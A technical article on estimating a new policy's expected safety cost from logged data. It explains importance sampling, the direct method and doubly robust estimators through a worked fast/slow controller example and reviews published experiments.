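# Doubly robust and model-based off-policy estimates of safety cost

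## Estimating a new policy's safety cost from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision-making policy would perform, using data that a different policy produced. A policy is any rule, fixed or randomised, for choosing actions, such as a treatment protocol, a driving controller, or a system that picks which advertisement to show. Researchers in statistics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, developed these methods for cases where running the new policy is expensive, risky, unethical or illegal (Jiang and Li, 2016, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Most of this work estimates reward, but the same methods can estimate harm if the old records note how much harm followed each decision. An operator can then compare the estimate with the harm it is prepared to accept before the new policy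 controls anything. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a "deployment gate".

An analyst can check a constraint on a classifier by running the classifier on existing data and counting the results. This does not work for a new policy, which would have taken different actions and reached different situations, because the data do not show what would have happened next. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, therefore treat certifying a safety constraint as an off-policy evaluation problem in its own right.

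### The decision process and its cost limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman's 1999 book on the subject, which Routledge publishes, studies a single controller with several objectives, for example low delay together with high throughput. The process consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a cost function $c(s,a)$ that is never negative, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns each action a probability $\pi(a|s)$. Over a run of $H$ steps its expected cumulative safety cost is

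$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and $J_r(\pi)$ is the same sum with reward in place of cost. The aim is to make $J_r(\pi)$ as large as possible subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where the number $d$ is the cost limit.

This limit applies to the average cost. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, call it a soft constraint, unlike a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step. A policy can satisfy a soft constraint and still do serious damage in some runs, which even an accurate estimate of $J_c$ does not show.

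The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, produced the logged data, and the target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose cost the operator wants to know. Sometimes $\pi_b$ is a program whose action probabilities are recorded, but often it is not. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) starts from a fixed dataset of safe and unsafe runs from an unknown behaviour policy.

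We use a small example throughout. A controller makes one decision, whether to go fast or slow. Going fast leads to harm with probability 0.30, and going slow with probability 0.02. Harm has a cost of 1. The behaviour policy goes fast 10% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. The target policy goes fast 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272. The cost limit is $d$ = 0.20. The operator's logs therefore have a reassuring harm rate, about a quarter of the limit, but the target policy exceeds the limit by 36%.

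### Importance sampling

One remedy is to reweight the logs until they resemble what the target policy would have produced. The statistical identity behind this is short. For a quantity $x$ with distribution $p$, observed only under another distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[x]=\sum_x x\,p(x)=\sum_x x\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[x\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Now let $x$ be the total cost of a whole run. The probability of a run is a product of the starting-state probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities. The environment is the same under both policies, so everything cancels from the ratio except the actions. What remains is the cumulative ratio

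$$\rho_{1:H}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

a product of one importance ratio per step. The analyst needs to know how each policy chooses and nothing about how the world responds. With $n$ logged runs, indexed by $i$, the trajectory-wise importance sampling estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c^{(i)}_t .$$

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, noticed that this formula multiplies early costs by ratios that have no bearing on them. An action at step 5 cannot change the harm at step 2. Their per-step version (they call it per-decision) weights each cost only by the ratios up to its own step:

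$$\hat J_{\text{step-IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\,c^{(i)}_t .$$

Suppose the example had two decisions in a row and the controller went fast on the first, where the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The per-step formula gives the first cost a weight of 9. The trajectory-wise formula gives it a weight of 81 if the next action is also fast and 1 if it is slow. The behaviour policy goes fast a tenth of the time, so this weight also averages 9. The two estimators therefore agree in expectation, but the trajectory-wise one is noisier.

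They coincide when there is only one decision. Of 1,000 logged runs, about 100 are fast, and about 30 of those end in harm. Each of these 30 has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. About 18 slow runs also end in harm, each with a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The weighted total is 270 + 2 = 272, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.272, the true cost. The estimate varies from sample to sample because the number of harmful fast runs has a standard deviation of about 5.4, and each such run adds 0.009 to the estimate. This gives a standard error of 0.0485. Under a normal approximation, the estimate falls below the limit of 0.20 about 7% of the time.

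The estimate is right on average only if the denominators are right. If the analyst has to guess the behaviour policy and puts its probability of going fast at 0.15 instead of 0.10, the ratio for fast drops from 9 to 6 and the average estimate falls to 0.182, which is under the limit. Jiang and Li also require that the target policy not depend on the logs used in the estimate. If an optimiser chose a policy because its estimated safety cost was low on these logs, an estimate from the same logs will again be too low.

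### Overlap

Every ratio divides by a behaviour-policy probability, so the method fails where that probability is zero. Precup and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy is "soft", with a positive probability for every action in every state. For evaluating one given policy, it is enough that $\pi_b(a|s)>0$ wherever $\pi(a|s)>0$, a weaker condition called overlap. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that evaluating a policy requires data coverage only along that policy's own trajectories, whereas searching for the best policy requires coverage along the best policy's trajectories.

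Missing overlap can only bias an importance sampling estimate of cost downwards, because actions absent from the logs are counted as having zero cost and true costs are never negative. Suppose the behaviour policy always goes slow. The logs then contain no fast runs, every importance ratio is 0.1, and importance sampling returns 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 on average. This estimate omits the 0.27 that comes from going fast.

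When the behaviour policy rarely takes actions that the new policy often takes, the estimate is still correct on average but much less precise. If the behaviour policy went fast 1% of the time, the ratio would be 90 and the standard error at 1,000 logs would rise from 0.0485 to about 0.156.

The overlap between the two policies shrinks multiplicatively over several steps. In a run of five such decisions, with undiscounted costs, the target policy goes fast on all five with probability 0.59 and the behaviour policy with probability 1 in 100,000, so the cumulative ratio for an all-fast run is 59,049. A log of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no such run. In logs without one, the trajectory-wise estimate averages 0.47, against a true cost of 1.36. The estimate is still unbiased because most of the remaining 1% of logs yield enormous overestimates. An operator who draws a single log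 will get an estimate below the true cost about 83% of the time, and below a sixth of it about 70% of the time. Per-step weighting reduces the problem, because only the fifth cost needs all five ratios, but does not remove it. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, describe the variance of standard importance sampling as exponential in the horizon. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, trace the difficulty of long horizons to this diminishing overlap.

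The same gap appears in current work on AI agents. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) lists the established responses to missing support: restricting the actions, restricting the policy, or extrapolating under additional assumptions, which requires a model.

### The direct method

A direct method uses no importance ratios. It fits a model of cost to the logs and computes the target policy's cost inside the model. For one decision, with $\hat c(s,a)$ as the predicted cost, the estimate is

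$$\hat J_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a|s^{(i)})\,\hat c(s^{(i)},a).$$

For longer runs a prediction of the immediate cost is too little, and the cost-to-go function takes its place. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ and action $a$ onwards when the target policy makes all later choices. It obeys a recursion,

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_c(s',a')\right],$$

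with fewer steps remaining each time and zero at the end of the run. An analyst can fit the transition probabilities and costs first and then solve the recursion backwards from the last step. Le and colleagues proposed a route that needs no model of the transitions, fitted Q evaluation, for long runs with discounted cost. It starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$. For every logged transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$ it forms the target value $c+\gamma Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the target policy would take in $s'$, whatever the log records there. An ordinary regression of these values on $(s,a)$ gives $Q_k$, and the procedure repeats. Substituting the target policy's action at $s'$ is what lets one policy's log yield another policy's cost-to-go.

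Jiang and Li report that model-based estimators have low variance and negligible bias when the state representation is exact and every state and action appears often enough in the data. Real problems rarely meet these conditions. Most combinations of state and action never occur in the log, so the model has to generalise. The model may also be misspecified, meaning that the true cost lies outside what the chosen class of models can represent. More data does not fix misspecification, and Jiang and Li stress that the resulting bias is in general hard to quantify from the data.

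In the running example, suppose the cost model shrinks its prediction for the rarely seen fast action towards the logged average of 0.048. It predicts 0.10 for fast, whose true cost is 0.30, and correctly predicts 0.02 for slow. The direct method then estimates the target policy's cost as 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092. This is less than half the limit of 0.20, although the policy actually violates that limit.

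A check against the logs would show only a small error. Averaged over the behaviour policy's actions, the model predicts 0.028 where the true figure is 0.048, a shortfall of 0.02. The target policy goes fast nine times as often, so the same mistake about fast produces a shortfall of 0.18 when averaged over that policy's actions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) identified this as a general problem, because the analyst fits the model without regard to the target policy, and the model may therefore be accurate mainly in regions that the target policy hardly visits.

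### Bias, variance and mean squared error

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average over many hypothetical logs and the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters around its own average from one log to the next, and the standard error is the square root of that variance. Mean squared error combines the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat J-J_c)^2\right]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

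Dudík and colleagues worked out both parts for one-step problems. The bias of the direct method is the model's average error on the actions that the target policy would choose, and the number of logs does not appear in it. Its variance, for a model fitted beforehand on separate data, comes only from differences between the situations in the log. Importance sampling with known behaviour probabilities has no bias, and its variance contains a term that grows roughly as one over the probability of the logged action. In the running example, where there is only one situation and the model is fixed, the figures are these:

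| Estimator | Average estimate | Bias | Root mean squared error, 1,000 logs | Root mean squared error, 50 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.092 | −0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Importance sampling | 0.272 | 0 | 0.0485 | 0.217 |

The two errors are equal at about 73 logs. Below that number the wrong model is the more accurate estimator by this yardstick.

Experiments confirm that the best estimator depends on the circumstances. Dudík and colleagues turned nine classification datasets into one-step decision problems by revealing the loss for a single randomly chosen label per example, so they knew the behaviour probabilities exactly. Importance sampling was unbiased, as theory predicts. The direct method, using a linear loss model that fitted poorly, had a much larger bias and did significantly worse on all nine datasets. One-step problems with known behaviour probabilities suit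 importance sampling about as well as any could. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared thirty-three estimators in eight sequential environments, some with runs of 250 or 1,000 steps, and found no consistent winner. Fitted Q evaluation, a direct method, came within 10% of the best estimator in 23.7% of conditions, against 4.7% for the strongest importance sampling variant. A large mismatch between the policies made every method less accurate but favoured direct methods when data were scarce. Severe misspecification favoured hybrids of the two approaches, such as the doubly robust estimator.

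These rankings use squared error, which penalises an estimate 0.1 too high as much as one 0.1 too low. In the running example with 50 logs, ranking by squared error would favour the direct method, even though that method passes the violating policy every time.

### Why the sign of an error matters

Algorithms that search for a policy under a cost limit commonly fold the limit into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

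$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right).$$

The algorithm improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the estimated cost is above $d$ and lowers it if the estimated cost is below $d$. Overestimating reward and underestimating cost both make a bad policy score better on this objective than it should.

Cost estimates differ from reward estimates in that they must be compared with a fixed limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still be useful as long as they rank the options correctly. If a model overstates the reward of every policy by the same amount, the choice between them does not change. If it understates the cost of every policy by 0.08, the ranking is still correct, but the estimate for the target policy in the example drops from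 0.272 to 0.192 and falls under the limit. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, draw the same distinction and report that policies trained to keep a plain cost estimate under the limit can violate it once deployed.

Wu and colleagues note that the best value of $\lambda$ is zero once the estimated cost is below $d$. The objective then contains only the reward. In the running example, the limit actually allows a policy to go fast at most 64% of the time. Under the shrunken model, however, a policy that always goes fast costs 0.10, so every possible policy appears to meet the limit. If going fast earns more reward, an optimiser that relies on this model will move past the 90% policy to one that always goes fast, whose true cost is 0.30.

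An error of the same size in the other direction would put the target policy at 0.452, and the operator would correctly reject it. Overestimates also exclude policies that meet the limit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can hold back reward. An operator who rejects a safe policy loses some performance and can collect more data, but accepting the 90% policy because of the 0.092 estimate leads to harm in 27% of runs.

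## Doubly robust estimation: correcting a cost model with logged outcomes

The direct method estimated the target policy's cost at 0.092 because its model predicts harm in 10% of fast runs. About 30% of the logged fast runs ended in harm, which is evidence that the model's prediction is too low. A doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the model's estimate and adds a correction for such errors. It uses importance ratios to account for how rarely the behaviour policy goes fast.

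Doubly robust estimation predates its use for policies, and Dudík and colleagues credit the estimator's form to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. They explain it with a survey that some people do not answer. A pollster can weight each answer by the inverse of the estimated probability that a similar person responds, or can predict answers from age, sex and income. The doubly robust estimate uses both methods and is unbiased if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are accurate.

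### The one-step estimator

For a single decision, let $\hat c(s,a)$ be the model's predicted cost and let $\hat c(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\hat c(s,a)$ be that prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. On average, the direct method falls short of the true cost by

$$J_c(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_s[\hat c(s,\pi)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[c-\hat c(s,a)].$$

The right-hand side is the model's mean error on the target policy's actions. Every logged run supplies one such error, the observed cost minus the predicted cost, so importance sampling can estimate the mean error just as it estimates a mean cost. Adding that estimate to the direct method gives

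$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat c(s^{(i)},\pi)+\frac{\pi(a^{(i)}|s^{(i)})}{\pi_b(a^{(i)}|s^{(i)})}\left(c^{(i)}-\hat c(s^{(i)},a^{(i)})\right)\right].$$

In the running example, the model predicts 10 harms among the 100 fast runs, but 30 occur. Each of the 20 extra harms has a weight of 9, so together they add 180, or 0.18 per logged run. The slow runs add nothing on average, because the model's prediction for them is right. Adding 0.18 to the model's estimate of 0.092 gives 0.272, the true cost.

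The proof that this works in general is short. Suppose that the ratios are correct and the model is a fixed function, and write $c(s,a)$ for the mean cost of an action. In a given state, the correction averages over the behaviour policy's choices to

$$\sum_a\pi_b(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\left(c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\right)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,c(s,a)-\hat c(s,\pi).$$

Adding $\hat c(s,\pi)$ cancels the model and leaves the target policy's true expected cost. The argument holds for any $\hat c$, however bad.

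The doubly robust (DR) estimator still needs overlap. If the behaviour policy always goes slow, as in the earlier example where importance sampling returned 0.002 on average, DR returns 0.092 because there are no fast runs to correct the model's prediction for fast. For actions missing from the log, DR relies on the model alone, and the resulting error can be positive or negative. A DR estimate can also be negative, although cost cannot. In a log of 50 runs with six fast ones and no harm, the correction is about −0.110 and the estimate is about −0.018.

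The argument also requires a model that does not depend on the runs used for the correction. A model fitted on those runs has smaller errors on them than on new ones, which shrinks the correction. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce every logged outcome, the correction is zero and DR reduces to the direct method. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) therefore suggests fitting the model on one part of the data and evaluating the policy on the other.

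Splitting leaves fewer runs for each task. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, address this by swapping the roles of the two parts and averaging the two results, now called cross-fitting. Each result is unbiased, so their average is too. They also note that the model and the target policy may come from the same dataset, as long as the runs used for the correction are separate from both. An operator can therefore choose a policy using a cost model, and even if the model's mistakes influenced that choice, a fresh log will correct them on average.

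### Two meanings of "doubly robust"

In the older, statistical sense, the name refers to two chances of getting the answer right. The analyst does not know the behaviour policy and estimates it, as $\hat\pi_b$. Let $\Delta(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)$ be the model's error and let $\kappa(s,a)=\pi_b(a|s)/\hat\pi_b(a|s)$, which equals 1 when the estimated probability is right. In this notation, Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is

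$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}]-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(1-\kappa(s,a))\,\Delta(s,a)\right].$$

The bias is zero if either the model or the probabilities are right everywhere. When both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so with a 10% error in the probabilities, the bias is only about a tenth of the model's error, whereas the direct method's bias is the model's full error. The same formula gives the bias of importance sampling if the model's error is replaced with the whole cost.

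If the analyst estimates the behaviour policy's probability of going fast as 0.15 when it is 0.10, then $\kappa$ is 2/3 for fast, and the DR bias is 0.9 × 1/3 × (−0.20) = −0.06. DR then averages 0.212, compared with 0.182 for importance sampling with the same wrong probability and 0.092 for the direct method. Only the DR average exceeds the limit of 0.20, and only by 0.012. With 1,000 logs, the standard error of DR is about 0.030, so a single DR estimate falls below the limit about a third of the time.

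The doubly robust estimator can also be more biased with two wrong inputs than the direct method is with one. If the analyst guesses a probability of 0.04, $\kappa$ is 2.5 and the bias is +0.27, compared with −0.18 for the direct method. Dudík and colleagues state that none of the three estimators dominates in general, and that in practice neither the model nor the estimated probabilities are usually accurate.

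Jiang and Li use "doubly robust" in a second sense. They assume that the behaviour policy is known, so DR is unbiased whatever the model predicts and does not need a second chance. A good model then reduces variance. Which sense applies depends on the log. If a program chose the actions and recorded its probabilities, the operator only has to worry about noise. If human drivers or clinicians chose them, the probabilities have to be estimated with a model, and the product-of-errors result above applies.

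### Sequences of decisions

Jiang and Li's extension to longer runs rests on rewriting per-step importance sampling as a recursion. Let $\rho_t=\pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_b(a_t|s_t)$ be the ratio for step $t$ alone. Working backwards from $\hat J_{H+1}=0$, the per-step estimate for one run is

$$\hat J_t=\rho_t\left(c_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}\right).$$

Each step now looks like a one-step problem. The state is $s_t$, the action is $a_t$, and the "cost" is $c_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}$, whose expected value is the cost-to-go $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$. The one-step correction therefore applies at every step, with a fitted cost-to-go function $\hat Q_c$ as the model and $\hat V_c(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\hat Q_c(s,a)$ as its average over the target policy's actions:

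$$\hat J_t=\hat V_c(s_t)+\rho_t\left(c_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}-\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

The estimate for the run is $\hat J_1$, and the estimate for the log is the average over runs.

Suppose the controller makes two decisions, with undiscounted costs and the same wrong model. The model's average cost is 0.092 with one step left and 0.184 with two. Its predicted cost-to-go for going fast at the first step is 0.10 + 0.092 = 0.192. In one logged run, the controller goes fast and causes harm, then goes slow without harm. The doubly robust estimate is 0.092 + 0.111 × (0 − 0.02) = 0.0898 for the second step and 0.184 + 9 × (1 + 0.0898 − 0.192) = 8.26 for the first. Per-step importance sampling would have given 9. Either number alone is a very poor estimate of the true cost, 0.544, and only the average over many runs is informative.

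We can prove that the estimate is unbiased by induction backwards from the end of the run. After the last step, it is trivially right on average. If $\hat J_{t+1}$ is right on average from every state $s_{t+1}$, then $c_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}$ averages to $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ for each state and action. When we average over the behaviour policy's choice of $a_t$, the ratio turns $\pi_b$ into $\pi$, as in the one-step proof, and the correction averages to $V_c(s_t)-\hat V_c(s_t)$, where $V_c$ is the true expected cost from a state onwards. Adding $\hat V_c(s_t)$ gives $V_c(s_t)$, so $\hat J_t$ is also right on average, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

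Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same estimator by another route, which does not require a fixed and known number of steps. They start from per-step importance sampling and subtract quantities whose average is zero, known as control variates. Written out without the recursion, the estimate for one run is

$$\hat J_1=\hat V_c(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\left[c_t+\gamma\hat V_c(s_{t+1})-\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

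with $\hat V_c(s_{H+1})=0$. The bracket compares the model's prediction before a step with its revised prediction after the step. If the model is perfect and nothing in the environment is random, every bracket is zero and the importance ratios have nothing to multiply. If costs or transitions are random, even a perfect model leaves brackets that are not zero, and a cumulative ratio in the thousands can multiply one of them.

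### Where the variance comes from

Jiang and Li's main theorem separates these sources of noise. Let $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\mathbb{V}_t$ be the mean and variance given everything in the run before state $s_t$, and let $\Delta=\hat Q_c-Q_c$ now be the error in the cost-to-go. For a single run,

$$\mathbb{V}_t[\hat J_t]=\underbrace{\mathbb{V}_t[V_c(s_t)]}_{\text{state}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{V}_t[\rho_t\Delta(s_t,a_t)\,|\,s_t]\big]}_{\text{action}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathbb{V}_{t+1}[c_t]\big]}_{\text{cost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\gamma^2\rho_t^2\,\mathbb{V}_{t+1}[\hat J_{t+1}]\big]}_{\text{later steps}}.$$

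For a log of $n$ runs, the variance is this quantity at $t=1$ divided by $n$. The formula for per-step importance sampling is the same except that $Q_c$ replaces $\Delta$ in the action term, because per-step importance sampling is DR with a model that always predicts zero.

The state term arises because some states are more dangerous than others and the run happened to reach this one. The cost term is the randomness of harm once the state and action are fixed, magnified by the squared ratio. The later-steps term carries forward the variance of the rest of the run, also multiplied by a squared ratio, so variance compounds with the length of the run. Only the action term contains the model's error. That term arises because the behaviour policy chose one action out of several, and a perfect model reduces it to zero by supplying the costs of the actions not chosen.

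The running example has a single state and a single decision, so the state and later-steps terms vanish. The remaining terms are easy to compute, and the last column uses a normal approximation:

| Estimator | Action term | Cost term | Standard error, 1,000 logs | Chance of an estimate below 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.655 | 1.701 | 0.0485 | 7% |
| DR, constant prediction of 0.048 | 0.464 | 1.701 | 0.0465 | 6% |
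| DR, wrong model (0.10 for fast) | 0.292 | 1.701 | 0.0446 | 5% |
| DR, perfect model | 0 | 1.701 | 0.0412 | 4% |

Although the direct method's cost model understates the harm from going fast by two thirds, using it in the doubly robust (DR) estimator removes more than half of the action term of the variance and introduces no bias. Even a perfect model lowers the standard error by only 15% compared with importance sampling, because most of the variance is cost noise. At 50 logs, DR with the wrong model has a standard error of 0.200, so the direct method, with an error of 0.180, still has the lower mean squared error. DR matches the direct method at about 62 logs, while importance sampling does so at 73.

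A bad enough model increases the standard error. If the model predicted 0.70 for fast, its error of 0.40 would exceed the true cost of 0.30, and the standard error would rise to 0.0536. If someone tries to add caution by giving DR a model that deliberately overestimates cost, the correction removes that caution on average and leaves extra noise.

Even a perfect cost model cannot stop variance from compounding over several steps. For a run of five decisions like those in the example, with a true cost of 1.36, the standard error at 1,000 logs is about 3.6 for per-step importance sampling and about 2.9 for DR with a perfect model.

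Jiang and Li's proof of the theorem assumes that the noise in the immediate cost is independent of what happens next, given the state and action. Safety problems often violate this assumption. A crash usually does, because it both incurs a cost and changes the state. The exact variance has an additional term, $2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_t[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c_t,\hat J_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t)]$. If a crash makes further harm more likely, this term tends to be positive and the theorem understates the variance. If a crash ends the run, the term tends to be negative. The proof of unbiasedness does not use the assumption.

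### A lower bound for tree-shaped processes

For tree-shaped processes, Jiang and Li determine whether the noise that remains even with a perfect model is a defect of DR or would affect any estimator. In these processes, the state is the entire history of observations and actions, so exactly one path leads to each state. This setting suits an analyst who does not know whether the latest observation is enough to predict what follows. For simplicity, Jiang and Li drop discounting and assume that the whole reward, or here the whole cost, arrives at the end.

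Their tool is the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how precisely data can determine a quantity. The unknowns are the probabilities of each next observation after each history and action. Suppose the behaviour policy reaches a particular history and action with probability $P_0$ and the target policy reaches it with probability $P_1$. In $n$ runs the log contains about $nP_0$ examples of what comes next, and the estimated probabilities cannot be more precise than that number of draws allows. An error in them affects the target policy's expected cost in proportion to $P_1$. The contribution to the variance is therefore $P_1^2/(nP_0)$ times $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the expected cost after the next observation, where $k$ is the number of actions so far. Since $P_1/P_0$ is the cumulative ratio (1 before the first action), summing over all histories gives a minimum variance, per run, of

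$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H}\sigma_k^2\,\rho_{1:k}^2\right].$$

No unbiased estimator can have a variance below this bound, and the same bound applies to the mean squared error of biased estimators as the data grow. DR reaches the bound when its model is perfect. Its variance rises gradually as the model gets worse, until it equals that of importance sampling when the model predicts zero everywhere.

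The result depends on the tree structure. If different paths can lead to the same state, an estimator can pool the evidence from all of them. Jiang and Li derive a bound for that case that is never higher than the tree bound and can be much lower, because it replaces the cumulative ratio with the ratio of how often the two policies visit a state and action.

### Removing transition noise with DR-v2

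Jiang and Li also propose a variant, DR-v2, for analysts who trust their model of the transitions more than their model of the costs. Ordinary DR subtracts $\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$, which averages over all the next states that might have followed. DR-v2 subtracts a prediction for the next state that did follow, so that good or bad luck in the transition cancels:

$$\hat J_t=\hat V_c(s_t)+\rho_t\left(c_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}-\hat c(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\eta_t\,\hat V_c(s_{t+1})\right).$$

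Here $\eta_t=\hat P/P$, where $\hat P$ is the model's probability of the transition that occurred and $P$ is the true probability. The estimator is unbiased with the true $P$ in the denominator, because the subtracted amount, averaged over next states, equals $\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$. Since $P$ is unknown in practice, the analyst assumes that $\hat P=P$ and sets $\eta_t$ to 1.

That assumption introduces bias. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total difference between the true and modelled next-state probabilities for any state and action, and let $V_{\max}$ be the largest value that $\hat V_c$ takes. One step adds at most $\gamma\epsilon V_{\max}$ to the bias, and importance ratios average to 1, so they do not inflate it. Over the whole run the bias is at most

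$$\epsilon V_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t.$$

The bound grows with the length of the run. In an undiscounted run of 100 steps in which harm can happen only once, so that $V_{\max}$ is 1, a discrepancy of 0.002 allows a bias of up to 0.2, equal to the entire cost limit in the running example. A transition model that gives too little probability to dangerous states makes DR-v2 underestimate cost, and the logged transitions don't correct this error as they would in ordinary DR.

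### Experiments

In the one-step experiments of Dudík and colleagues, DR improved on importance sampling by about as much as the variance formula suggests. Its root mean squared error was lower on seven of the nine classification datasets, the same on one and slightly higher on the last. The largest gains came on the two smallest datasets, where importance sampling was noisy. The error fell from 0.194 to 0.142 on 214 glass samples and from 0.137 to 0.101 on 336 E. coli proteins. On these two datasets, the direct method also had lower errors than importance sampling (0.147 and 0.129), contrary to Dudík and colleagues' overall verdict against it, but DR was more accurate than both.

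They also tested DR on records of about 3.9 million browser cookies from visitors to an internet portal. The task was to estimate the average number of visits, 23.8, from a sample biased toward some kinds of user in a known way. With a linear model of about 5,000 features, DR reduced the root mean squared error by 13.6% on average, entirely by lowering variance, and the reduction was larger in smaller samples.

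Jiang and Li ran tests with sequences in three domains, using the same design in each. They trained a policy on one dataset and mixed it with the behaviour policy, which made up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the resulting target policy. They tried different ways of dividing a second dataset into runs for fitting the model and runs for computing the correction. In the first two domains, all rewards are zero or negative, so the estimators were in effect estimating cost.

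Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which a car receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the right-hand edge of its track. Jiang and Li shortened it to 100 steps by making each action last four times as long. The behaviour policy chose among three actions at random. They used 2,000 runs to train a policy and 5,000 for evaluation. Between 10 and 4,990 of the evaluation runs were used for the correction, and the evaluation was repeated more than 4,000 times. To build the model, they divided position and velocity into a grid and assigned the worst reward to any combination absent from the data.

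DR was most accurate at intermediate splits, where both the model and the correction had enough data. At its best split, it was more accurate than importance sampling with all 5,000 runs for all four target policies, and it also beat a variant that rescales the ratios. Even with a constant guess in place of the model, DR beat both most of the time. Mountain Car suits DR particularly well because its movements and penalties are deterministic, so an accurate model would leave only the noise from the random starting position. Jiang and Li also cut off estimates outside the range of possible values, which prevented the importance sampling estimators' largest errors.

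Unlike Mountain Car, the Sailing problem is random. A boat crosses a 10 × 10 grid while the wind changes direction at random, and the cost of each move depends on its angle to the wind. Jiang and Li used 1,000 runs for training and 2,500 for evaluation, with a model that smooths over similar states and actions. DR's lead was smaller here, and rescaled importance sampling did as well at two of the four mixtures. When the target policy was 75% behaviour policy, DR with a 3:2 split clearly beat every other method, including the plain model, and swapping the two halves of the data improved it further.

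Thomas and Brunskill observe that the plain model outperforms DR in parts of Jiang and Li's own results. They attribute this to the bracketed terms in the formula above. When transitions or rewards are random, the ratios multiply noise in those terms that the model does not have. Jiang and Li report that in Sailing, DR clearly beats the model only where the two policies are most alike and the ratios are smallest. An operator considering a policy very different from the current one would have larger ratios, so DR may not have a clear advantage.

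Jiang and Li's third domain uses data from the KDD Cup 1998, a data-mining competition about a charity's mailings. The reward is the money donated, each run has 22 steps, and the twelve actions are different kinds of mailing or no mailing. They fitted a simulator to the data and treated it as the truth, so that they had a true value to compare the estimates with. They then generated 3,754 runs from it, as many as in the original dataset. They used DR-v2 in place of ordinary DR and swapped the halves of the data. DR-v2 was the best estimator at every mixture, averaged over about 5,000 repetitions. It beat rescaled importance sampling when the policies were far apart and beat the model when they were close.

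This is weak evidence for DR-v2 in general, because Jiang and Li tested it in the situation it was designed for. Their transition model was almost perfect, since they built it by the same method as the simulator, but their reward model could use only three of the five features that determine reward. In Thomas and Brunskill's own experiments, DR-v2 did not outperform the original.

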